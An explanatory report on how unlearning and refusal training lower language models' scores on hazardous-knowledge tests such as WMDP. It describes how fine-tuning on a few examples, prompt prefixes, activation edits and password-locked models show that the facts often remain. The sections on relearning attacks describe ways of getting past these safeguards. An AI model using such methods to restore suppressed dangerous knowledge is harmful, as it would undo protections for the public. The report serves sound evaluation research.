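# Knowledge tests on which language models knew far more than their default scores showed

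## What a knowledge test measures and how a low score can mislead

A knowledge test for a language model is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the model's score is the share it gets right. Developers and government institutes use these tests to compare models and, in some fields, to judge risk. For example, a model that cannot answer questions about dangerous pathogens looks safer than one that can. That judgement assumes that a low score means the model lacks the knowledge, which is usually true. But some models have scored poorly on a test and then answered far more of it correctly after someone asked differently or trained them a little further, apparently using knowledge they already had.

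### From weights to answers

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. If enough documents say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, "Canberra" becomes a likely continuation of "The capital of Australia is". In that sense the weights store the fact. Because they contain no table where an examiner could look it up, the ordinary way to test for the fact is to supply some text and see what follows. Two texts about the same fact can give quite different results.

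To write an answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text, runs the model again and repeats. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 55% and "Canberra" 40%. With the same weights, its expected score on that question is zero under greedy decoding, which always produces Sydney, and 40% under plain sampling. Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes intermediate text before its final answer, and that text becomes part of the input for everything after it.

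### Scoring

One way to score a knowledge test is to let the model write freely and grade the result. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, a guide from a research organisation that runs many such tests, describes two common methods, using a text-matching rule to extract the final answer or having a second language model grade it. The choice of grading model can shift the score noticeably. A refusal, a response in which the model declines to answer, earns no credit under this kind of grading, even if the answer is stored in the model's weights.

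Evaluators can also skip the writing and read the log-probability of each candidate answer, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that text. For an answer of several tokens the logarithms add up:

log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token *i* | question and earlier tokens)

If "Can" has a probability of 0.41 and "berra" then has 0.98, "Canberra" has a probability of about 0.40 and a log-probability of −0.91. "Sydney" still ranks first, with a probability of 0.55 and a log-probability of −0.60, but the evaluator can see that the right answer was a close second, which they couldn't tell if the model had only written "Sydney". Longer answers have more negative terms to add up, so evaluators often divide the total by the answer's length before comparing.

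Multiple-choice tests allow a shortcut, because the model only has to choose a letter. The most important such test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a public measure of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Academics and technical consultants wrote the four-option questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, because publishing the dangerous information itself would help attackers. The conference version has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity), down from 4,157 in an early draft.

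Li and colleagues tested whether a proxy of this kind tracks the knowledge it stands in for. They used 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The two models they tried scored about the same on those as on the public biology set, both before and after training meant to remove the knowledge.

Li and colleagues scored WMDP by taking whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest logit, the raw number behind a token's probability, and ignoring all other tokens. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, instead took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and counted a refusal whenever it was not one of the four letters. A model whose most likely next token begins a refusal could therefore get a question right under the first method and fail it under the second, so a score depends on the scoring method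 as well as the model.

### Refusal training and unlearning

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. They first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a question with the answer the model should give. Refusal training is any fine-tuning that makes the model decline harmful requests. It changes how the model responds to a question but isn't designed to erase the facts behind the answer. For their own tests, developers may use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, so that they don't mistake refusals for ignorance.

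Unlearning aims, more ambitiously, to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. Li and colleagues argued that it would protect better than refusals, because an attacker who got past an unlearned model's refusals would find nothing useful. Their method aimed to disrupt the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, when the input was hazardous text, and to keep them steady on ordinary text so that the model stayed useful for everything else.

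If the method works as intended, the WMDP score falls towards the level of guessing and other scores barely change. But a model would get the same scores if it still held the facts and could no longer use them to answer the questions.

### Why a low score usually looks like ignorance

Changing how a knowledge question is asked normally changes the score by a few points at most. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant with so few questions, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied about as much. The set-up matters more on long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, changing only the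 scaffold (the program that runs the model and supplies its tools) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

The scaffold sometimes matters more or less than this pattern suggests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored from 69.8% to 92.3% on the long workflows of *PolyWorkBench* (2026), depending on the scaffold. On the 36 AI research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), switching among three scaffold settings changed no model's best-of-three score by more than 0.035.

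In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them resubmit answers without feedback on whether they were correct. Scores rose by 0.1 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by an average of 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. It is hard to tell how much of the larger gain reflects untapped knowledge, because the exam requires reasoning as well as recall. The scoring also credited a question if any submission was correct, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

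Still, the general picture explains why people take a low knowledge score at face value. An agent can fail a software task because it chose a bad tool or ran out of budget. A four-option question offers few such excuses. It requires no tools, the right answer is already on the page, and a single letter finishes the job. Even flattery fails. Telling a model that it is a world-class expert does not reliably raise its accuracy on hard academic questions, as Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found. Li and colleagues drew the natural conclusion about WMDP when they wrote that low-scoring models "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". (They were more careful in the other direction: a high scorer may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps of an attack.)

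The weakness in this reasoning is that it relies on small prompt effects on a science exam, which tested facts that nobody had tried to suppress. Those effects are much weaker evidence about a model whose developer has deliberately used training to suppress its knowledge of a subject.

### Headroom and recovered share

In this report, the default score is what a model gets when asked in the ordinary way. Elicitation means using better prompts, reasoning, fine-tuning or other methods to get a model to show an ability it already has. Headroom is the difference between the default score and the best score that elicitation reaches without teaching the model the tested facts. The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions.

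Where training has pushed a score down, it also helps to know how much of the loss came back. That is the recovered share:

recovered share = (score after elicitation − default score) / (score before suppression − default score)

A hypothetical model scores 70% before suppression, 30% after it and 60% after elicitation. Its default score is now 30%, which is what an ordinary user would see. Headroom is at least 60 − 30 = 30 points, and the recovered share is (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 75%.

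Guessing inflates all of these scores. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, it should score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 70% therefore corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, 60% to knowing about 47%, and 30% to knowing only about 7%. The recovered share is 75% with or without this correction, because the correction rescales every difference by the same factor. However, the recovered share means almost nothing when suppression was slight. For example, a model that fell from 70% to 68% and came back to 69% has recovered half its loss.

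Scores near chance also need careful interpretation. Blind guessing on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so luck alone would be very unlikely to produce a score of 30%. But that score need not reflect much knowledge, since models can sometimes find the answer from clues in the options. Epifantsev and colleagues point to earlier work in which models did this without seeing the question.

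### Three ways to hide a fact

Hidden knowledge is knowledge stored in a model that its ordinary answers do not show, and there are three ways it can come about.

A model may score low because later training changed how it responds to a subject, suppressing answers that were once easy to elicit. Refusal training and unlearning do this on purpose, and an experimenter can do it by training a model to give bad answers unless a password appears. Researchers often have a score from before the suppression, so they can calculate what share of the lost performance has been recovered.

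Other models fail because the question lacks the cue they need to recall the fact, not because the fact has been suppressed. The weights store facts as likely continuations of text, so a model may produce a fact after one kind of text but not after another. A model that always saw a name before its description in training may fail to recall the name when given the description first. The language of the question can also matter.

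A model may also store the right answer but rarely produce it. If it writes the correct answer to each question 2% of the time, it will look ignorant on a test that allows one attempt per question. Pass@k measures the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If the attempts are independent, this model's pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. For a question with millions of conceivable answers, that is a sign that the model has some relevant knowledge. On a four-option question it would be worthless as evidence, since ten blind guesses include the right letter about 94% of the time. Even with open questions, someone still has to pick the right answer out of the hundred, which an ordinary user may be unable to do.

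### What counts as a real exception

A low score counts as a real exception to the usual pattern only if elicitation raises it substantially, because a small gain, such as six points on GPQA-Diamond, can be noise. Noise can't explain a gain of thirty points on a test with more than a thousand questions.

The method must also not have taught the model the tested facts, which is harder to verify. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In their example of translation from French, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English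 dictionary into the prompt is not.

Fine-tuning raises the same problem, though less visibly, because it can teach a model new facts as well as bring out facts it already knew. Greenblatt and colleagues note that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it is not always clear which of the two has happened. An experimenter can check by fine-tuning the model on one set of facts and testing it on another set that the first doesn't help it answer.

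Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few natural examples that met both conditions, so they built models with deliberately hidden abilities. They also point out that it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, since an untried prompt might still bring it out. A successful elicitation can show that a low score was misleading, but if elicitation fails, either the model's ignorance or a weak method could be the reason.

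## Hazardous knowledge unlearned from Zephyr-7B and recovered by light fine-tuning

Zephyr-7B is an open-weight chat model with about seven billion parameters. In 2024 Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, RMU, to it. The unlearned version scored close to chance on WMDP's biology questions (WMDP-Bio), while its general knowledge seemed almost untouched. Later that year another group fine-tuned the unlearned version on five short texts and recovered nearly all of the lost score.

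### How RMU, NPO and DPO lower a score

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 32 in Zephyr's case, and each layer turns one set of activations into the next. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) interferes near the bottom of the stack. The developer first collects a forget set, which consists of text on the hazardous subject, and a retain set of harmless text. On the forget set, training adjusts the weights of a few lower layers until their activations resemble a fixed vector of random numbers. On the retain set, it penalises any drift from the activations that the original model produced. As a formula, training minimises

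loss = mean ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · mean ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ is those of the original model. The random vector is u, c sets its size, and α sets the weight given to drift on harmless text.

After RMU training, the upper layers receive noise whenever the input concerns a hazardous subject. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe the effect as close to an on–off switch in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Once a hazardous term appears, the activations stay distorted for every later token in the prompt, and the model writes gibberish. But RMU doesn't change the weights of the upper layers, so any facts stored in those layers remain.

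Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works on answers instead of activations. Let P be the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and P₀ the probability that the original model assigned to it. NPO trains the model to lower

log [P(hazardous answer) / P₀(hazardous answer)]

Gradient ascent, a cruder method, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the hazardous text less probable. Its push doesn't weaken as the text becomes improbable, so it can easily wreck the model. NPO's push weakens as the ratio falls, which makes it more stable. Even so, plain NPO ruined the first models that Łucki and colleagues trained with it, so they added a term that rewards correct answers on harmless subjects.

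For comparison they also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of refusal training. Each training example pairs a question with a preferred response and a rejected one. On hazardous subjects the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected response was the correct option, so training raised

log [P(refusal) / P₀(refusal)] − log [P(correct option) / P₀(correct option)]

NPO uses only the part of this expression that concerns the answer. Ordinary refusal training encourages refusals and may not change how the model ranks the four answer letters. The DPO training used here also made the correct option less likely, which probably explains why the DPO model did badly even when the scoring ignored refusals.

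### What five or ten examples brought back

Łucki and colleagues scored each model by the most probable of the four letters. They then fine-tuned it lightly and scored it again.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Default score on WMDP-Bio | After 5 examples from the forget set | Recovered share | After 10 examples from the retain set | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | – | – | – | – |
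| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 94% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 51% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 81% | 57.0% | 80% |

Fine-tuning the RMU model on five examples recovered about 94% of the points lost to unlearning [(62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9)]. The five-example scores are the researchers' best, so a typical run may have recovered less.

Li and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning an RMU model on the whole forget set restored the score. But the forget set contains the kind of facts that the test covers, so the model might have learned them again. The gain from fine-tuning on only five examples is easier to interpret. It was 32.5 points on 1,273 questions, or about 414 more correct answers. The five examples for RMU were abstracts of scientific papers, which could not have contained more than a small fraction of those answers.

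The ten-example runs make it even less plausible that fine-tuning taught the models the hazardous facts. They used text from the retain set, which by design excludes the hazardous material, and the RMU model still gained 31.7 points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely. Łucki and colleagues call this text unrelated, which is fair for the tested facts, but it was still biology. For NPO and DPO, they had also turned it into four-option questions, so fine-tuning gave those two models, but not the RMU model, practice at answering in the test's format.

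The drop was smaller on the cybersecurity questions, where RMU had lowered Zephyr's score from 42.6% to 27.7%. Fine-tuning on five examples raised it to 41.7%, again recovering 94% of the loss.

The NPO model recovered the least on biology, which Łucki and colleagues took as a sign that NPO might remove knowledge more deeply. NPO also did more damage to general knowledge. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, fell from 58.1% to 52.1% under NPO, but only to 57.1% under RMU. Since fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples restored the NPO model too, its hazardous knowledge seems to have become harder to reach rather than been erased.

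To rule out new learning, Łucki and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and, as each model ran, cancelled the shift that unlearning had introduced into its activations. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly above the original. Such a crude correction seems unlikely to have supplied hundreds of biological facts. With the same correction, the NPO model scored 45.1% and the DPO model 50.7%.

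Another internal method, reading the answer from the activations at each intermediate layer, failed on RMU. Even the best layer gave only 31.8%, against 66.2% in the original model. An evaluator relying on that method alone would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The format of the question could also change the result. An early DPO model, trained only on questions in chat format, scored 28.7% in that format and 46.8% without it.

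A model can recover its score on four-option questions without becoming fully usable again. Łucki and colleagues found pieces of text that, when placed before each question, raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% without changing its weights. Some of the most effective ones left the model unable to hold a coherent conversation, and when it regained that ability, its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

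### Eight unlearning methods on a second model

Zephyr might have been a special case. In 2025, Che, Casper and colleagues reported a larger experiment in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. For each method, they saved eight versions of the model from different stages of training, and they added one public model, for 65 in all. They then tried 11 elicitation methods on these models, of which five changed only the prompt and six tampered with the model's activations or weights.

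For each method, the table shows the version that best combined a low WMDP-Bio score with general usefulness. MT-Bench tests longer written answers, so it roughly indicates whether the model could still write.

| Unlearning method | Default score | Best prompt-based result | Best tampering result | MT-Bench (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
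| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Representation rerouting had the best overall balance. It would have looked like a success if tested with prompts alone, because the best prompt raised its score by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40.

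Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. It recovered more than 30 points for every method that had kept the model useful, and no run needed more than 16 updates to the weights or 128 examples. A single update recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, rose only to 36%. That resistance is not much of an achievement, because the model could barely write and its MT-Bench score had fallen to 0.12.

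These results are weaker evidence than the Zephyr ones that the model still had the facts. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers from the forget set, so part of each gain could be new learning. That part is unlikely to be large, because the fine-tuning used so few examples.

Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning, using the better of two kinds for each model, matched or beat the best prompt-based method on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of them, it also did at least as well as private prompt-based methods from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. This comparison with prompts may be the more useful finding for evaluators, because those who fine-tune a model will seldom underestimate what a clever prompt could get out of it.

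### Why unrelated text can bring facts back

Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text can restore knowledge the text does not contain, partly because unlearning changes very little of the model. Łucki and colleagues traced the drop in score to small sets of weights, 0.9% of the total for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Disabling those weights raised every model's score by at least ten points. If such a small part of the model is blocking the facts, fine-tuning only has to disturb that part, and many kinds of text can do so. Even storing the weights at lower precision can bring unlearned answers back, without any training.

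This does not explain why some texts work better than others. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to shared topic. They argue that many unlearning methods lower the probability of each token in the forget set but leave the associations between tokens intact, so relearning one part of a passage can restore the rest.

They demonstrated this with lists of first names. They trained Llama-2-7B, an older model from Meta, to memorise lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then applied unlearning until it never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on extracts that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to write "Mark" again, although the new training text didn't contain that name. How often it did so depended on how strongly the original training had linked the names. The model produced the pair on all 100 test prompts when it had occurred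 seven times in the original lists, on 23% when it had occurred three times, and on none when it had occurred once.

Hu and colleagues also tested this on WMDP. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr on general, publicly available information about the subjects of 15 questions, after checking that it gave no direct answers to the test. The models then answered 70 questions without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 marked the answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr averaged 5.92. A version unlearned with NPO averaged 1, the lowest possible mark, and rose to 5.08 after fine-tuning. GPT-4 judged the quality and relevance of the answers, which is looser than checking facts against a key, but the result suggests that recovery can extend beyond multiple choice. RMU models were a partial exception, since they relearned multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions.

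If topic is what matters, text closer in topic should work better, and in the experiment with names it mostly did. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, a list of women's names did so 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish even though it contained the linked name, which fits the theory badly.

In February 2026, Yoon, Hong and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that shared sentence form matters more than shared topic for recovering unlearned knowledge. In BLUR, a later benchmark by Hu and others, text on closer topics had produced stronger recovery. But the sets of text differed in size, so training on the larger ones had involved more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and compared the best results, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared.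 On Harry Potter trivia, meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

They then tested the effects of topic and form separately. They started with a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned biographies of 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test asked for those ten authors' full names. One set of fine-tuning examples asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born, while another asked for the full names of different authors. The examples about different authors consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. When the unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, the examples about the same authors brought back none, even though they contained those names. Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that training on sentences of the same form pushes the weights in much the same direction as training on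 the forgotten sentences would.

Their experiment controls for topic better than the earlier ones did, but it differs from WMDP in several ways. The facts were invented, and the model had learned them in fine-tuning as rigid question-and-answer sentences. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB (another training-based method), not RMU. Models learn hazardous biology from many differently worded documents, so form may matter less there. The ten-example runs on Zephyr can't separate topic from form either, because their text shared both a broad subject and a form with the forget set. The form was scientific papers for RMU and four-option questions for NPO and DPO. Both explanations require that the facts survived unlearning.

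### Newer methods and the problem of broken models

Later unlearning methods have done little better. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026), Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 methods to four models, including Zephyr. They then fine-tuned the models produced by 11 of the methods on 50 documents from the forget set, with the same budget each time.

Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.8% on WMDP-Bio. Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, cut that to 26.9%, NPO to 52.9% and DPO to 64.1%. After relearning, all three versions scored between 68.7% and 69.8%. The Zephyr model unlearned with RMU gained 27.8 points on its average over the biology and cybersecurity questions, recovering about 99% of what it had lost. The Zephyr model unlearned with NPO again recovered less, about 72%.

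Ataee and Triantafillou observe that, on Zephyr and both Llama models, scores rose most after relearning for the methods that had looked best before it. This is partly arithmetic, because if every version returns to roughly the same score, the one that fell furthest has to rise the most. On Llama-3.1-8B, the recovered shares for WMDP-Bio were nearly equal, at 97% for Adaptive-RMU and 98% for NPO, so a lower default score made a method neither more durable nor more fragile.

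In the fourth model, Qwen3-32B, ten of the 12 methods left the biology score slightly above the original 81.5%, so there was almost nothing to recover.

A small gain after relearning can also mean that the model has collapsed, not that the unlearning is durable. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA left WMDP scores near chance, and relearning added at most 1.2 points. But the same models had lost the ability to answer almost anything, scoring between 24% and 27% on general knowledge, where the original had scored about 66%.

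TRIAGE is a way to spot such cases by estimating how much unlearning has changed the influence of a model's individual weights on hazardous text, harmless text from the same field, and general text. On Llama-3.1-8B, versions with large changes on hazardous text but small ones on general text regained 6 to 30 points. The collapsed versions also had large changes on general text.

A large gain can mislead too. Gradient ascent had left Zephyr close to chance on everything. Relearning raised its average WMDP score by 16.5 points, but its general-knowledge score rose even more, from 26.3% to 54.5%. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that fine-tuning had partly repaired a broken model rather than restored the targeted knowledge. Fifty documents on hazardous subjects could hardly have taught Zephyr that much general knowledge, so it presumably still held those facts as well. But because gradient ascent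 had blocked its knowledge in general, the rise in the WMDP score is not evidence of anything specific to hazardous facts.

Testing general knowledge before and after fine-tuning is enough to show whether fine-tuning repaired a broken model or recovered specific knowledge. When Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr on five examples, its MMLU score went from 57.1% to 58.0%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose by 32.5 points. The model was not broken beforehand, and it mainly recovered the knowledge that RMU had targeted.

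## Testing whether recovered facts were stored or newly taught

When fine-tuning appears to recover facts, one objection is that the training taught the model the answers. The five abstracts that restored Zephyr's biology score could not have contained hundreds of answers, but a model may also learn from training text what the test's questions look like, or which kinds of option tend to be right, and then guess better about facts it never stored.

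Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that fine-tuning can raise a model's score without recovering stored facts. They wrote four-option questions about the invented authors in TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark, and gave them to Phi-1.5, a small model released before the benchmark existed. Fine-tuning on 100 to 500 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on the rest, which were about other people. Phi-1.5 had no stored facts about these authors, so the gain must have come from regularities in the questions. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained on TOFU without the authors to be forgotten still answered many questions about them correctly.

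Feng and colleagues extended the objection to prompts. Łucki and colleagues had raised an unlearned model's score to about 54% with a 100-token prefix. A prefix of that length, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, can encode about 1,500 bits, and Feng and colleagues estimated that encoding the correct answers behind that score would take about 1,430 bits. So the prefix could in principle have contained the answers. That seems unlikely, because the search for the prefix used fewer than ten questions and had no access to the other answers.

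### What it would mean to remove a fact

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates stored facts from newly taught ones. They first defined what it means to remove a fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. In an imaginary second world, it was founded in 1949, and every document gives that year. Someone trains a model in each world and applies the same unlearning method to both. The method has removed the fact if nobody could tell from the finished weights which world a model came from. The weights may still differ, because training involves chance, but the differences must not depend on the founding year.

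In symbols, the condition is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights after training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the right answer. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two equally likely answers, it is at most one bit, and it is zero if the weights don't help predict the right answer.

This standard is much stricter than requiring a low score. A model that always answers 1949 when asked what year the WHO was founded scores zero, but anyone who knows that its developer trained it to avoid the right answer can infer 1948. Deeb and Roger accept that the standard may also be stricter than safety requires, since making a fact hard enough to recover might be sufficient. It also makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Anyone can rule out that the WHO was founded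 a million years ago, but general knowledge isn't enough to tell whether it was founded in 1948 or 1949.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Nobody can calculate the mutual information between billions of weights and an answer, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They collected independent facts, so that knowing all but one of them would not help someone guess the last. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 does not help someone date the release of Pac-Man.

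They split these facts at random into two sets, T and V, and applied unlearning to both. Then they retrained the unlearned model on T and tested it on V. If the facts are independent, training on T cannot teach V. But if unlearning has only blocked access to facts of this kind, restoring access to T may also restore access to V.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of four-option questions:

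- Years asks for the dates of major events in the 20th century.
- MMLU is the general-knowledge test, with its subjects grouped so that T and V come from different fields.
- WMDP-Deduped has 785 biology and cybersecurity questions, which remained after aggressive filtering of the original 3,260 to remove overlapping facts and questions that test skills.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years. Deeb and Roger had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning before they could unlearn them.

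T contained 628 facts and V contained 157. Each test was run with two different choices of V, which gives a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points.

The experiments tested RMU and two other unlearning methods. One, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The other trains the model on incorrect answers. The main results use a strength for each method that lowered accuracy on the material to be kept by no more than 5%. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used four-option questions.

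All three methods failed to remove the facts that the model had learned in pretraining. After retraining on T, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on V. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong on Years that accuracy on the material to be kept dropped to 25%, retraining brought back a high score on the forgotten dates.

### What a recovery rate of 88% means

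The 88% is what Deeb and Roger call the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

Retraining the original model as well is a sensible precaution. If practice with four-option questions raises scores by itself, it should raise both numbers.

However, the recovery rate is a plain ratio of two accuracies, so a model gets credit for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80%. An unlearned model that knows nothing would score about 25%, and its recovery rate would be 25 / 80, or 31%. To correct for this, subtract the chance level from both scores. A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 0.88 × 80 = 70.4%, so

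chance-corrected recovery = (70.4 − 25) / (80 − 25) ≈ 83%

The correction is larger when the original model is weaker. With an original score of 60%, the same 88% becomes 79%. Both corrected figures still support the conclusion that most of the knowledge was there, but the raw ratio exaggerates how complete the recovery was. The corrected figure equals the recovered share if unlearning lowered the default score exactly to chance and retraining leaves the original model's score unchanged.

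The choice of training settings adds a smaller bias. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, recorded the best of six passes through the data, and chose the learning rate with the highest accuracy on V. Taking the best of many noisy results raises the reported score a little, most noticeably when the true score is near chance.

### The exception of the invented birthdays

On Random Birthdays, the recovery rate was under 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. It stayed high for RMU.

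Guessing alone would produce a recovery rate of at least 25%, even if the original model was perfect. If the original knew nearly every birthday, a rate of 35% would be a chance-corrected recovery of about 13% at most. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%, or about 49 right answers out of 157. Blind guessing would give 39 on average, and picking the best of many runs could explain much of the difference. So these two methods left little or no knowledge that the test could detect.

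The 31.2% also helps answer the objection about teaching, because it shows that retraining on some birthdays teaches a model almost nothing about the others, unlike the training on TOFU questions. Deeb and Roger could not run this check on the pretrained facts, because any capable model has already been trained on text about Juan Carlos and Pac-Man. For those sets, the claim that training on T does not teach V depends on how carefully they chose and filtered the questions.

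The researchers also checked that retraining can recover birthdays known to be in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they applied unlearning to only the second half, leaving the weights that stored the facts untouched. Accuracy fell to 35% on the targeted birthdays and was 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 83%.

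Deeb and Roger suspect that unlearning works better on facts taught by fine-tuning because fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They had only one dataset of such facts, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, benchmarks in which a model is taught invented facts and then made to unlearn them will overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes pretrained knowledge.

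The result was also sensitive to duplicate names in the dataset. In an early version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and most of the recovery under the two methods disappeared.

### Facts that could escape the test

A low score on V doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method might hide each fact separately, for instance in a different layer. Undoing the changes that hid the facts in T would then leave those in V hidden, although the weights still held both.

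That possibility matters more now because newer methods do well on the test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with RMU and several newer methods. Their most resistant method on the two WMDP sets, MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, alters the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, which researchers often associate with factual recall.

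| Facts | Original score | RMU, before retraining | RMU, after retraining on T | MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, before retraining | MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, after retraining on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

RMU again failed, with a recovered share of about 88% on Years and 90% on cybersecurity. Its 62% on biology is harder to interpret because that model's general knowledge had dropped from 65.1% to 45.5%. The newer method kept general knowledge within about 1.5 points of the original, and accuracy on the targeted facts stayed fairly close to chance after retraining.

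Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to where in the activations each method acts. Most unlearning mainly changes a few dominant directions, along which the activations vary most across the forget set. Many facts share those directions, so retraining on some facts reverses the change for all of them. CIR and MCU concentrate the changes in minor directions, which Xiao and colleagues describe as holding information specific to each example. That may be real progress, but it is also close to the fact-by-fact hiding that Deeb and Roger warned about, and low scores after retraining are consistent with either.

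The test format is another limitation. Deeb and Roger measured recovery only with four-option questions. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned Zephyr models, accuracy recovered if they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but not in the same way if they compared those of the answers' text, especially for models unlearned with NPO.

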